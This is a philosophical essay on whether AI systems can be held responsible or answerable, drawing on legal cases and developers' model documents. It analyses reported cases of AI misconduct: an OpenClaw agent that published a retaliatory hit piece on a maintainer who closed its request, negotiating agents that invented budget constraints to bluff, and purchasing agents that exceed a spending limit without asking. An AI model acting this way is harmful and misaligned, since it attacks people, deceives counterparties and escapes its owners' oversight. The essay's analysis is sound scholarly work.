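Tesber lacks any desire to avoid killing people, but it also lacks countless other desires, and not every absence explains what happened. According to Arpaly and Schroeder, a lack of rain can explain why crops failed because rain could easily have come. The crops would also have survived if aliens had granted eternal life to everything on Earth, but the lack of such an intervention doesn't explain the failure because nothing like it was ever likely. Altehenger and colleagues apply the same test to Tesber, whose designers could easily have given it a desire to avoid killing people, which would have made it stop.

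This test also exempts toddlers and dogs. A dog that bites someone also lacks an intrinsic desire to avoid killing people, but its biology means it could not easily have had one, so on this account the lack of that desire does not explain the bite.

This makes blameworthiness depend on whether an engineer could have rebuilt the agent, which seems irrelevant. Watson invented Psychlops, a creature that wants only food and kills people to get it, as an example of something too simple for malice. Tesber wants only profit. Even if an engineer could have rebuilt Tesber and nobody could have rebuilt Psychlops, it is hard to see how that could make one killing ruthless and the other merely dangerous. Altehenger and colleagues also argue that it would not be so bad if dogs and toddlers turned out to be blameworthy in this sense, because this kind of blame licenses no punishment or other adverse treatment.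 That is consistent, but it matters less whether machines deserve blame that commits people to so little.

Hakli and Mäkelä object that a robot's character is not its own. They argue that robots cannot be responsible because other agents designed their goals and values, which makes robots like people who have been manipulated. Altehenger and colleagues are more convincing on this objection. They reply that Travis would still be ruthless if evil neuroscientists had made him so. His history might make it unfair to sanction him, but it would not make him kind. This seems right, and it shows that we can evaluate an agent's character even when it might be unfair to sanction the agent.

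If Smith and Talbert are right that attributability is enough for resentment, Tesber is an appropriate target of resentment as well as disapproval. Altehenger and colleagues acknowledge that combining this view with their own seems to have implausible implications, and instead assume that attributability is just one form of responsibility. Their modest conclusion therefore depends on dividing responsibility into different forms, which Smith rejects.

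### Companies as a precedent

People already hold some non-human things responsible. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that companies and AI systems raise parallel questions and may deserve parallel answers. He defines an *intentional agent* as something with states that represent how things are and how it would like them to be, and the ability to act on both. He thinks companies and nation states, unlike an unorganised crowd of pedestrians, really are agents of this kind, because social scientists cannot explain what they do without treating them as agents.

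His example of why this matters, which he takes from Philip Pettit, is the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found the company sloppy from top to bottom, yet the law held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster. Holding the company itself responsible would have filled the gap. List is careful to add that filling a gap proves nothing, since blaming a hurricane would fill one too. An entity is fit to be held responsible only if it meets three conditions:

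- **Moral agency.** It can judge its choices as right or wrong, permissible or impermissible, and respond appropriately to those judgments.
- **Knowledge.** It has the information it needs to make such judgments, or reasonable access to it.
- **Control.** It can choose between its options.

List thinks well-organised companies can meet all three conditions. They have compliance departments and ethics committees, and they are what Pettit calls *conversable*, meaning that others can challenge their actions with reasons and get reasons back. He thinks AI systems could in principle meet the conditions too, though in 2021 he thought existing systems did not. He believes regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems meet the conditions or their legal representatives take on full responsibility. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a published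 comment on List's article, objects that requiring moral AI is too onerous, because it is technically difficult and there are other ways to check a system's quality.

List would disagree with Altehenger and colleagues about Tesber. Tesber has a goal and acts on information, so it is an intentional agent, but nothing in the story suggests that it can judge its choices as right or wrong. By List's conditions, it is no more fit to be held responsible than a non-human animal, which also acts on goals without being able to assess them. Altehenger and colleagues don't require this capacity, because they ask what Tesber's conduct expresses rather than what Tesber can understand.

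### Where a company's understanding comes from

One objection to the analogy with companies is that a company can respond to moral reasons because it employs people who can, whereas an AI system employs nobody.

List answers that it doesn't matter how a company responds to reasons, as long as the company as a whole does so. An AI system would need a different mechanism. He also denies that a group's attitudes are just those of its members. Suppose a ferry company will open a new route only if the harbour is deep enough, the crew is ready and the weather is usually calm. Each of its three directors doubts a different condition and accepts the other two, so each thinks the company should not open the route. But two of the three directors accept each condition. If the company votes on the conditions separately and then applies its policy, it will conclude that it should open the route, which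 none of its directors believes. List cites formal results showing more generally that, to stay consistent, a group may have to adopt views that its members' opinions on the same issue do not determine.

The example shows that a company can reach a judgment that belongs to none of its members, but not that the company understands anything without them. Everyone who voted knew how a shallow harbour can damage a ship, and whoever set the policy knew why that matters.

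Knudsen (2025), in *Groups and Second-Person Competence*, adapts Darwall's idea that an accountable agent must be able to take another person's claim on it as a reason. He divides this competence into three abilities: sympathising with others, acting on that sympathy, and assessing one's own conduct through attitudes such as guilt. He focuses on loosely structured groups, such as beachgoers who could save a drowning swimmer together, but also makes the general point that a group can exercise its abilities only through those of its members. A country, for example, wages war by having its soldiers fire their guns. He observes that someone who demands an apology from a company will not be satisfied with apologies from individual employees. The company's own decision-making procedure has to take up the demand. People still carry out that procedure, and if Knudsen is right about what the competence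 involves, some of them must be capable of sympathy and guilt.

*Relationships, Authority, and Reasons* (2021) defends a less demanding account for corporations. Its central requirement is that a corporation be able to recognise its relations of authority with other moral agents. It characterises this ability by its function, which makes the account easier to extend to machines. An AI agent that obeyed its owner's order to stop, but not the same order from a supplier, would at least behave as if it recognised who had authority over it. This behaviour would not settle whether the agent took the owner's authority as a reason or had only learned whose words to follow, which is the question Darwall's original notion was meant to raise.

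List goes further than the analogy and suggests that companies are themselves AI systems, with people in place of electronics, so corporate responsibility is already an example of AI responsibility. This is a legitimate use of the words, but it doesn't help answer the objection. When a passenger complains to the ferry company, somebody who could have been a passenger reads the complaint. The people whose writing and ratings shaped a language model also understood complaints, but they aren't there to consider a new one. Companies are good evidence that an accountable party need not be a single mind that feels guilt, but because every company has had people in it who understand, they aren't evidence that a party with no understanding anywhere inside it can be accountable.

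There may be cases between full responsibility and none. Knudsen argues in *A Pluralist Approach to Joint Responsibility* that philosophers have concentrated on groups whose abilities mirror those of a competent individual, and have overlooked groups that lack one or more of those abilities but still attract resentment and similar attitudes. An AI system might likewise lack some of these abilities and still attract such attitudes. However, the fact that people resent something is only weak evidence that they should, and resentment towards a group may be fitting towards its members rather than the group itself.

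### A licence to evaluate

Besides permission to disapprove, developers and users usually want accountability to provide an explanation of what happened, some assurance that it will not happen again, and a way to recover what they lost. Altehenger and colleagues say explicitly that an agent can be blameworthy in their sense without deserving punishment or being obliged to justify itself. They add that society will still need incentives, deterrents and compensation schemes.

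In *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, Altehenger and Menges argue for extending blame to machines because it serves functions such as letting people protest, show commitment to a norm, and start a conversation about whether the conduct was wrong. All three can work through other people, so they don't depend on the machine's reaction. They may not depend on its being blameworthy either, since protesting against an innocent party can also make a norm clear. The 2024 paper replies that such blame might be justified on balance but would still be unfitting, like laughing at a joke that is not funny.

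An evaluation can also be informative. Calling Tesber ruthless, and not just faulty, implies that a better camera would not have saved the man, and that passengers should expect similar conduct wherever following a rule reduces profit and nobody is watching. A developer who drew this conclusion would test Tesber on other empty roads and change its goal. But the developer could run the same tests without disapproving of anything. The evaluation is probably more useful to users, who cannot run thousands of tests and often have to rely on one another's warnings.

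Adding Tigard's sanctions to these evaluations does not produce the kind of accountability humans have. When a court fines a human driver for ruthlessness, it does so because of what he did and what that shows about him, and he can understand the fine as a response to that. People disapprove of Tesber because of its desires, but they sanction it because of the results they expect the sanction to have, so they could do either without the other.

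Answerability would connect them. If Tesber could defend its choice, a forum could consider the defence, reject it and impose a consequence on that basis, roughly as Bovens's definition describes. Answerability is also the form of responsibility that developers and users have most reason to want. But to be answerable, a system needs more than desires. It has to be able to apply a norm to its own choice, and the case for attributability is deliberately made without claiming that any machine can do this.

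### The purchasing agent's priorities

How to judge the $740 order depends first on how the agent came to place it. If the order log shows that the agent added up the total, registered that it was over $500 and went ahead to get the discount, the owner can fairly call it cavalier about instructions, at least if its designers could easily have made it give the limit more weight. If the software compared each item with the limit and never added up the total, the overspend doesn't show that the agent is cavalier, much as someone who steps on your foot because another person pushed them doesn't show disregard for you.

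Whichever it was, the owner can suspend the card, and Tigard would count this as holding the agent responsible. The suspension is not a punishment the agent deserves for being cavalier. The owner can also ask why the agent spent $740 instead of ordering less paper and asking about the rest. By List's conditions, the agent may well have had the knowledge it needed, since it had the prices and the limit, and it had control if it could have stopped at $500. But it has not been shown that the agent can judge what it may do with someone else's money. Without that ability, its reply about the discount may help the owner find out what went wrong, but the agent is not answerable for the purchase.

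## The case that only people can answer for an AI system

If the purchasing agent cannot answer for the $740 order, somebody else will have to. Many lawyers and philosophers think a person always had to. On their view, people answer for an AI system as they answer for a dog or a delivery van, however fluently it explains itself. One of the AI professionals whom Nguyen and colleagues interviewed compared AI to a dog that bites someone, since the victim sues the owner and not the dog. But dog owners know that dogs bite, whereas an AI system may do something that none of the people behind it chose, foresaw or could have stopped.

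### Harm that nobody chose

This is the responsibility gap that Andreas Matthias described in 2004. It arises because people are responsible for what they do only if they have enough control over it and know what they are doing, two conditions that Coeckelbergh (2019) traces to Aristotle in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*. The maker of an ordinary machine can predict how it will behave, but a machine that learns from experience may behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could predict or control. It then seems unfair to blame either of them, and if the machine isn't responsible, nobody is. A language model usually stops learning before people use it, but the argument still applies because its developer cannot predict how it will respond to every request.

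Robert Sparrow reached a similar conclusion about autonomous weapons in 2007. Suppose an uncrewed aircraft, acting on its own assessment, bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Sparrow considered three candidates for responsibility and rejected all three. The programmers built a system that makes its own choices and told the army so, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up child does. The officer who launched the aircraft neither ordered the attack nor could have foreseen it. The aircraft cannot be responsible because nobody can punish something that cannot suffer. Because Sparrow thought a war is just only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it, he concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

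People who think that only humans can answer for AI agree with Sparrow that the machine itself cannot be held responsible. They therefore have to show that he and Matthias are too quick to excuse the humans, or accept that some systems should not be in use.

Coeckelbergh also points out that there may be too many candidates for responsibility. When a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, those who might have shared responsibility included Uber, the software developers, the car's manufacturer, the person in the car, the pedestrian and the state regulator. He adds that there are "many things" as well as many hands, since a faulty sensor may give bad data to software that works as intended. Better records of who built and changed each part would help with this problem but not with Matthias's, because a complete record might show that everyone did their job properly.

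### What people owe to those affected

Developers often defend explainable AI on the ground that people should understand the tools they use. Coeckelbergh adds that responsibility involves both an agent, who acts, and what he calls a *patient*, who is affected and may demand reasons. If a bank employee refuses a loan on an AI system's recommendation and cannot say why the system made it, she fails Aristotle's condition for responsibility because she does not fully know what she is doing. She also cannot give the applicant reasons for the refusal, and the applicant is entitled to them even if the employee doesn't mind acting without them.

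On this account, the bank owes the applicant an explanation, and the system's output is only material for it. It is enough if the employee can find out what is relevant to the applicant and tell him, since people rarely give or expect a full causal history of anything. Coeckelbergh thinks this is feasible if the system is transparent enough and its users are willing and able to imagine what others will ask. In high-frequency trading and some military uses, decisions come too fast for anyone to give reasons for them, and he says society should consider whether to allow so much automation there.

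Coeckelbergh assumes, rather than argues, that AI systems cannot be responsible because they lack freedom and consciousness. He sets aside whether this is a deep fact about them or a social convention. His argument therefore establishes only that people owe answers to those their systems affect, and it would still hold if an AI system could owe answers too.

The philosopher Shannon Vallor, Tillmann Vierkant and others at Edinburgh have turned the idea into a design proposal. In *Responsible Agency Through Answerability*, Hatherall, Keküllüoğlu and colleagues (2023) propose that engineers build autonomous systems to support answerability between people. Their poster *Exploring Stakeholder Perspectives on Autonomous Systems & Answerability* (2023) describes a move from explainable systems towards dialogue with people vulnerable to what a system does.

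Suppose the rejected applicant asks the bank's chat assistant why the bank refused him. An ordinary assistant might generate a plausible paragraph about his credit history and say that it is sorry. An assistant designed to support answerability would show him the income figure and lending rule on file, and mark anything the file doesn't explain. It would tell him which member of staff is responsible for the decision and can reverse it, send her his question and the file, and bring back a reply in her name. It would not defend the refusal itself at any point. If he objected that the income figure was two years old, it would pass this on to her as a challenge she has to answer.

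Such a system depends on the person who answers for it. Nguyen and colleagues use the term "nominal responsibility" for cases in which someone is formally responsible but has no authority to intervene. If the bank names an employee who cannot see how the model works or overrule it, the applicant can complain to a person but still gets no answer. Along with adopting the design, the bank must therefore give the employee the power to reopen the case.

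### Whose conduct it is in law

Courts have long made one party answer for what another did. Gervais and Nay argue in *The Phantom Agent* (2026) that existing law can deal with AI systems in this way without treating them as legal persons. They distinguish *status* (whether something has legal rights and duties of its own) from *attribution* (whose conduct an act counts as). A court can attribute an AI system's conduct to a company, and even treat that conduct as intentional for a particular purpose, without giving the system any legal status.

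This depends on how the law treats intention, which courts have never judged only by what someone privately thought. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a man who had signed a contract to sell his farm said that he had been joking. The court enforced the contract because the buyer could reasonably believe he was serious. American statutes also recognise contracts that "electronic agents" form with no human reviewing them at the time. Gervais and Nay say that the decision to use the software for such transactions supplies the intention.

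Gervais and Nay answer the responsibility gap with agency law, which covers people who act on behalf of others. In agency law, a *principal* (the party the agent acts for) who chooses to hand over discretion usually bears the risk of how the agent uses it, whereas Matthias treats lack of control as an excuse. Human employees also surprise their employers, who cannot escape liability just by saying so. Gervais and Nay therefore think that greater autonomy in an AI system strengthens the case for holding its principal liable.

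They add that many surprises are predictable in kind, if not in detail. In one of their experiments, two AI agents negotiated a software licence 100 times and invented budget ceilings and cost constraints that nobody had given them. A firm that knows this cannot easily claim that it had no way of foreseeing that its own agent might bluff a supplier. The experiment is weak evidence on its own, since it was a simulation that an AI coding tool largely designed, ran and evaluated, with little human direction. But if more careful work confirms the result, people will be able to call fewer harms unforeseeable.

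Criminal law is harder, because punishment normally requires a guilty mind. A trading system might manipulate a market in a way that no programmer or trader intended. Gervais and Nay would have prosecutors ask whether someone consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk in deciding to release the system. If nobody did, Gervais and Nay prefer civil liability, compulsory insurance or a compensation fund to convicting the software.

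A Canadian small-claims case shows that a court may need to say very little about the AI system itself. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in February 2024. Jake Moffatt had booked flights between Vancouver and Toronto after a grandmother's death. According to the chatbot on the airline's website, customers could apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. Its answer linked to a page with the opposite policy. Moffatt applied in time, but the airline refused. One of its representatives did admit that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot.

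According to the decision, Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from one of its "agents, servants, or representatives – including a chatbot", but did not explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that this "in effect" made the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". People often retell the case as if the airline had described the chatbot this way, but the description is the tribunal's. Rivers held that the chatbot was just a part of the website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether on a static page or from the chatbot.

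Rivers found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. The airline owed Moffatt a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer and lost money. The airline said the right information was on the other page, but it could not explain why customers should check one part of its website against another. It had to pay 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees, for a total of 812.02.

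The decision fits the view that only people can answer for an AI system, but it is weak evidence. The airline gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so Rivers had no reason to consider whether a more capable system could be responsible. He also found that the company had been careless, so there was no gap in responsibility to fill.

The responsibility gap arises when nobody has been careless. A company might test a chatbot thoroughly and still have to pay for an error that no test could have revealed. Paying would compensate the customer, but it would not show that anyone deserved blame, and Matthias and Sparrow were writing about moral responsibility as well as liability. *Can we Bridge AI's responsibility gap at Will?* examines a proposal to fill the gap for autonomous weapons by having a person accept liability in advance. It suggests that the effect may be limited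 even when the problem is that nobody can answer for the harm. A general who has agreed to take the blame can be punished, but her agreement does not help her give the families of the dead a reason for what the weapon did.

Defenders of the view can concede that nobody is to blame for some harms, because people can owe an answer without being at fault. Bernard Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Nobody should blame him, but it would be appalling if he refused to tell the child's parents what had happened. Similarly, the people who deploy an AI system can owe an account of why they used it, what precautions they took and what they will now change. The exchange that Bovens describes can still take place, although the victim has nobody to resent, which is a loss if they want to resent someone.

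### An agent whose owner nobody could find

All of this assumes that the victim can find those people. In February 2026, an AI agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a request to change matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts. The agent ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that lets anyone set up an autonomous agent. Scott Shambaugh, one of matplotlib's volunteer maintainers, closed the request. Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026) quotes his explanation that the project requires a human who can show that they understand any new code. The agent then wrote and published an angry article about him and, as Willison (2026) recounts, replied to the closure with a link to it.

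In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, his second post about the affair, Shambaugh gives reasons for the refusal that readers of the agent's article would not have expected. The project had set the task aside for beginners. He had spent longer writing it up than making the change would have taken, so that a newcomer could learn from it, and he thought this effort was wasted on an AI agent. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was not worth having anyway. But about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, mostly where people had followed a link straight to its article.

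When Shambaugh wrote that post, nobody had claimed the agent, and it was still active on GitHub, where matplotlib's developers work. He could not tell whether a person had told it to attack him. An OpenClaw agent has a file describing its personality, which the operator can write and the agent can change. The default version includes the lines "You're not a chatbot. You're becoming someone." Shambaugh thought instructions to be helpful, resourceful and opinionated might have been enough to prompt the attack. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue OpenClaw AI wrote and published 'hit piece' on a Python developer* reports that the agent published an apology, but Nguyen and colleagues note that it immediately went on submitting code to other projects.

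Shambaugh's post also describes a second falsehood. The technology site Ars Technica covered the story and quoted sentences he had never written. He complained, and the site admitted in a statement that AI had fabricated the quotations. AI-generated text had misrepresented him twice within a few days, but he had a publisher he could ask for a correction only the second time.

Nguyen and colleagues think the problem in cases like Rathbun's is more than a missing name. They argue that some arrangements of people, software and institutions make accountability impossible for as long as the arrangement lasts. They call this *constitutive unaccountability*. On their view, being accountable is a status, like being a company director. Institutions create the role and give it to parties they expect to be able to perform it, and in some arrangements no such party is available.

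To find out which conditions produce this, they analysed 15 academic papers, selected from 472 search results. They then reanalysed interviews with 27 AI professionals, 13 technical, seven legal and seven with a background in the social side of technology. From these sources they identified 20 conditions and wrote a diagnostic question for each, such as whether a specific person is accountable for harm or whether human oversight can keep up with the system's speed. They applied the questions to OpenClaw, using its documentation, an independent security analysis and Shambaugh's first account, and found 17 of the 20 conditions. The software has hundreds of contributors and no designated owner. Its licence disclaims all liability, it has no central off switch, and the agent published its attack before any human could have intervened.

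The figure of 17 is less decisive than it sounds. Several of the questions would get the same answer for any AI system, because they ask whether it is a legal person, whether it has the characteristics of a natural person, and whether it can understand or learn from consequences. Air Canada's chatbot would presumably fail all three, yet the tribunal had no trouble holding the airline responsible for it. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that OpenClaw's high score may partly reflect their choice of an unusually autonomous system.

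They do not think that all 20 conditions are equally hard to overcome. Measures that already exist, such as a clear allocation of duties within a company, would resolve some of them. Others would require new rules or a different system of liability. They consider accountability conceptually impossible only where every candidate lacks the necessary capacities, and their example is an AI system that cannot experience punishment or remorse. This does not undermine the view that only people can answer for an AI system, because its defenders never expected the system to answer for itself. Anonymous operators are a problem for that view, but a new rule requiring agents to be registered might solve it.

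In this case, the operator eventually came forward. According to Longterm Wiki's summary of Shambaugh's later post, the operator had neither told the agent to write the article nor read it before publication, but left the agent running for six days afterwards. The agent had also used models from several companies, so no single company could see everything it did. If that is accurate, there was a person who could explain the decision to let the agent publish unsupervised and the failure to stop it. But the operator could only guess, as Shambaugh had, why the agent attacked him.

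Proponents of this view will say that there was nothing more to learn, since software has causes and not reasons. But they should admit that knowing who ought to answer doesn't guarantee that anyone will. A registration rule would mainly affect operators who are willing to obey it. The remaining option is to ban systems that nobody takes responsibility for, as Sparrow recommended for weapons, but such a ban is much harder to enforce when anyone can download the software.

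### Whether the machine has to be left out

The arguments so far give good reasons to think that people must answer for AI systems, but they do not show that only people can. A hospital and its surgeon may both have to explain the same operation, and neither explanation removes the need for the other. Coeckelbergh assumes that only people can answer for AI systems, and he is not alone. Nguyen and colleagues found eight passages in their interviews where practitioners said, without giving a reason, that AI cannot be sanctioned. Whether software can be sanctioned is disputed, so that claim needs an argument.

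The best argument for holding only people accountable is practical. Like Véliz, Gervais and Nay fear that holding the system responsible would help the people behind it shift the blame. The system could also become a "different" person when that suited them, and any money it paid would ultimately come from its developer or user. Air Canada's defence suggests that companies will try to shift the blame if they can. But the tribunal rejected that defence in a paragraph, and a rule that a company remains fully liable whatever its system says would remove most of the temptation. A forum could then question the system as well as the company.

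Questioning the system may still be pointless if its answers don't give its own reasons. Support for that objection has to come from the arguments about feeling and commitment, or from evidence about how language models produce their explanations, because the need for human responsibility doesn't establish it.

### Who answers for the 740 dollars

On this view, the firm's owner should be questioning people rather than the agent, and is also answerable for the purchase. The agent had the company card, and the supplier could not have known about the $500 limit. Gervais and Nay say there is a strong case for holding a firm to what its AI system agrees if the firm presents the system as authorised to buy things and the seller reasonably relies on that. The firm will probably have to pay unless the supplier accepts a cancellation.

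The owner can then take the complaint to the company that sold the agent. If the software never added up the total, that company has to explain why it sold a purchasing tool that could not keep to a budget. If the fault lies in the underlying model, the seller may have to get an explanation from the developer, but it should not make the owner look for one. If the seller offered a hard cap on the card and the owner never switched it on, the owner is partly responsible.

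The agent's role is to keep a good record. When asked about the order, it should produce the prices, the total and the instruction it received, say that the total exceeded the limit, and name someone at the company that sold the agent. It should leave any defence of the purchase to that person.

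## Whether reliable compliance with a usage policy is enough

If the agent had kept to the limit, nobody would have to answer for the purchase. Much of what developers do before releasing a model is meant to secure this kind of compliance. They write a policy, train the model on it, and count how often the model still breaks it. If violations are rare enough, one might ask what anyone would gain from a system that could also answer for its conduct.

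### What a compliance rate tells you

Compliance is behaviour that matches what a rule requires, whatever the cause. A system can comply without being very predictable. It can also fail to comply in a predictable way, like a clock that is always ten minutes slow, which people can still use to catch a train if they know about the fault. Answerability differs from both because it concerns the reasons for the conduct, not how often the conduct fits the rule.

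A developer can use a compliance rate to compare two versions of a model or decide whether to release one. The rate is less useful to a user, because it is an average over many people's requests and hers may be unusual. She needs to know when the system is likely to go wrong so that she can check those cases. If a purchasing agent makes mistakes only on orders in foreign currency, the owner can place those orders personally and leave the rest to the agent. Answerability is useful mainly after something has gone wrong, or in a case nobody planned for. The owner can then find out whether the instruction was unclear, and the developer can find out whether the policy has a gap.

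### Conforming to a rule and following it

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines a pupil learning to write number series. The pupil is told to keep adding 2 and does so correctly up to 1000, but then writes 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher objects, the pupil says he went on in the same way. His earlier answers don't show that he had misunderstood, because they fit both "add 2" and "add 2 up to 1000 and 4 after that".

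Suppose the purchasing agent placed 400 orders before the one for $740, and every one came to less than $500. That record fits a limit on the total, a limit on each item, and a limit on the total that lapses when the discount is over 30 per cent. The $740 order rules out the first, at least if the agent was following a rule at all. More testing would rule out more candidates, but it could never leave just one, because anyone can construct another rule that agrees on every tested case and differs on an untested one.

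A developer can inspect the system and may find that the software never adds up the total. But Saul Kripke, whose 1982 book on Wittgenstein made this problem famous, argued that even a complete description of a mechanism does not settle which rule it follows. Machines have faults, and calling something a fault already involves comparing what the machine does with what it was supposed to do. A developer can therefore use the description to predict what the agent will do next, but not to tell which of its actions are mistakes.

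In *Some Reflections on Language Games* (1954), Wilfrid Sellars distinguished merely conforming to a rule from obeying it. Someone who obeys a rule does what it requires because the rule requires it, so she must have some grasp of the rule. Sellars saw that not all correct behaviour can be like this, because children would then have to understand the rules of language before they had a language to understand them in. He therefore described a third possibility, *pattern-governed behaviour*. A bee makes a particular turn in its dance because the turn belongs to a pattern that natural selection has preserved, although no bee has the pattern in mind. Children's first words are similar, except that the adults who correct them do know the rules.

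A language model's refusals seem to occur because they fit a pattern that developers rewarded with a rule in mind. A child eventually learns to use rules as adults do, to correct other people and to catch her own mistakes. It is much harder to say whether a language model ever does this or only produces another trained pattern that looks like it.

A sceptic can always insist on the second possibility, but could say the same of Wittgenstein's pupil and of every human employee. Employers still come to trust people, partly because people's answers to questions about a rule usually match what they later do. A record of conformity contains no such answers, so it leaves out some of the best evidence about which rule someone is following.

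### Two agents with the same record

Two hypothetical purchasing agents work under the same policy. They must not spend more than $500 on an order or let the first-aid supplies run out. If they cannot satisfy both rules, they must stop and ask the owner. Each agent complies with the policy in 9,990 of 10,000 orders, a compliance rate of 99.9 per cent.

The *random agent* breaks the limit on one order in a thousand, at random. The *conflict agent* breaks it only when the clauses conflict, which happened in 10 of the 10,000 orders. Each time, it bought the first-aid supplies and went over the limit without asking.

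| | Random agent | Conflict agent |
|---|---|---|
| Lapses in the first 10,000 orders | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of a lapse when the clauses conflict | 0.1% | 100% |
| Expected lapses in 10,000 orders on a building site where the clauses conflict in 5% of orders | 10 | 500 |
| Expected lapses in the first setting if a second copy of the agent has to approve every order | 0.01 | 10 |

The last row assumes that two copies of the random agent fail independently, so an order over the limit gets through only if both fail on it, which happens about once in a million orders. A second copy of the conflict agent is useless as a check because it approves exactly the orders it would have placed.

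Ordinary testing would probably not reveal the difference between the agents, because each has about a 37 per cent chance of a perfect score on 1,000 typical orders. But a tester who suspected that conflicts caused failures could write five orders in which the clauses conflict. The conflict agent would break the limit on all five, while the random agent would have about a 1 in 200 chance of breaking it at all. Anyone who knows this about the conflict agent can predict exactly when it will break the limit, although it complies no more often than the random agent.

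When the random agent goes over the limit on an order, the owner can sensibly ask how often this happens and whether a second check would catch it. Asking why it happened on this order and not the previous one has little point, because nothing about the order explains it. If the agent offers a justification anyway, the owner learns that it makes up justifications.

After a lapse by the conflict agent, the owner has more to ask. Did it register that both clauses applied? Why did it put the supplies before the limit instead of stopping to ask? Would it have done the same for printer paper, or if the bill had been $5,000? Each answer implies something about what the agent will do in the next conflict, so the owner can test it. The owner may also decide that the agent had good reason, because nobody answers messages on a Sunday and an injured worker can't wait until Monday. If the owner then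 exempts first-aid supplies from the limit, the conflict agent's lapses stop without any change to the agent, whereas no rewriting of the policy would stop the random agent's lapses.

Even the count of ten lapses depends on a decision about the rules. The conflict agent broke the policy only because the policy includes an instruction to ask. Without that instruction, any order in a conflict would break one clause or the other, and a compliance rate would be meaningless until someone had ranked the clauses.

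### Rules and reasons in the developers' documents

Two of the largest developers have published long documents on how their models should behave. One is Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which covers most of the company's Claude models but not some built for specialised uses. Amanda Askell wrote most of it, and Joe Carlsmith wrote significant parts. According to the document, several Claude models also contributed.

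Anthropic's earlier constitution was a list of separate principles. In *Claude's new constitution*, which announces the replacement, the company says it now thinks models need to understand why it wants them to behave in certain ways. It expects a model that has learned the reasons to do better in unfamiliar situations than one that applies rules mechanically. Anthropic also grants that specific rules and bright lines have advantages, such as making a model's actions more predictable, and it keeps a few absolute prohibitions. In Sellars's terms, the company is hoping for obedience to norms and not just conformity to them. It is an open question whether training on reasons produces obedience, since it might instead produce a model that conforms in more situations and is good at reciting the reasons.

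OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and in practice. He contrasts its rules about how to act with the emphasis on character and virtue in Claude's constitution. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach the model little about hard cases. The teacher in Wittgenstein's discussion of rule-following has the same difficulty, because a pupil cannot tell which rule is meant from examples that fit all the candidate rules.

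The documents differ less than this contrast suggests, because OpenAI doesn't want literal obedience either. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that the company wants models to understand what users, developers and OpenAI intend and value. In an example from the Spec, given in Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), a model helping someone compare job offers may consider that she once said she likes predictable hours, as long as it tells her it is doing so and lets her correct it.

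Compliance is harder to measure when the norm is faithfulness to what the owner intended. Anyone can check whether an order came to more than $500. But under a norm of faithfulness, the purchasing agent's remark about the discount becomes relevant, since an owner who set the limit to save money might have wanted the bargain. Someone then has to judge whether the justification is good. Developers who replace flat rules with norms of this kind can no longer treat compliance as a simple alternative to answerability, because they cannot establish that a model complied without assessing something like a defence of what it did.

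### Whose instructions count, and who gets an account

OpenAI's Spec ranks the sources of a model's instructions in a *chain of command*. OpenAI sets the outer limits, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model within what both allow. According to its *Model Release Notes*, OpenAI named the levels root, system, developer, user and guideline in September 2025. No one can override a root-level rule in a conversation, and a guideline is a weak default. The October revision left this order essentially unchanged.

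OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) says that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, and that its models should follow the chain of command rather than pursue that goal on their own initiative. The chain of command is partly meant to protect the company, since one of the three aims listed in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) was to shield OpenAI from legal and reputational harm.

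Anthropic also gives its own interests general precedence over those of users and of *operators*, the businesses that build products on Claude. The legal scholar Yuval Shany, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, credits the company with being open about this. He objects that Anthropic reveals little about how the constitution enters into training, and that it is unclear how its more specific guidelines rank against one another. The unclear ranking would matter to anyone judging a model like the conflict agent, because if two guidelines conflict and nobody outside the company knows which should prevail, a user cannot tell whether the model has done anything wrong.

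Taking instructions from someone is also different from owing her an account. A chain of command settles whose instructions prevail, but it doesn't by itself give anyone the right to an explanation. Some of OpenAI's principles for agents come closer to giving that right. Since September 2025, the Spec has compared the model to a consultant who works within a scope agreed with the client, including the costs. It has also included instructions to minimise irreversible actions and disclose them. The October revision made this duty to control and communicate side effects a user-level principle, which a user can waive, and added guidance on supporting human oversight and correction. A user who keeps these defaults should therefore get a report, and people should be able to correct the model. But a ranking of instructions isn't enough for the exchange in between, in which the model defends what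 it did and somebody weighs the defence.

Both documents describe what the companies are aiming for. OpenAI has said that its models do not yet fully reflect the revised Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents tests that measure how closely models follow the Spec.

### Refusing to help people break bad rules

A model that has learned to refuse requests to break rules may have learned to protect only rules that deserve obedience, or to protect any rule. A test with only good rules cannot distinguish between these possibilities. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) built a test that can, using rules that people have good reason to break.

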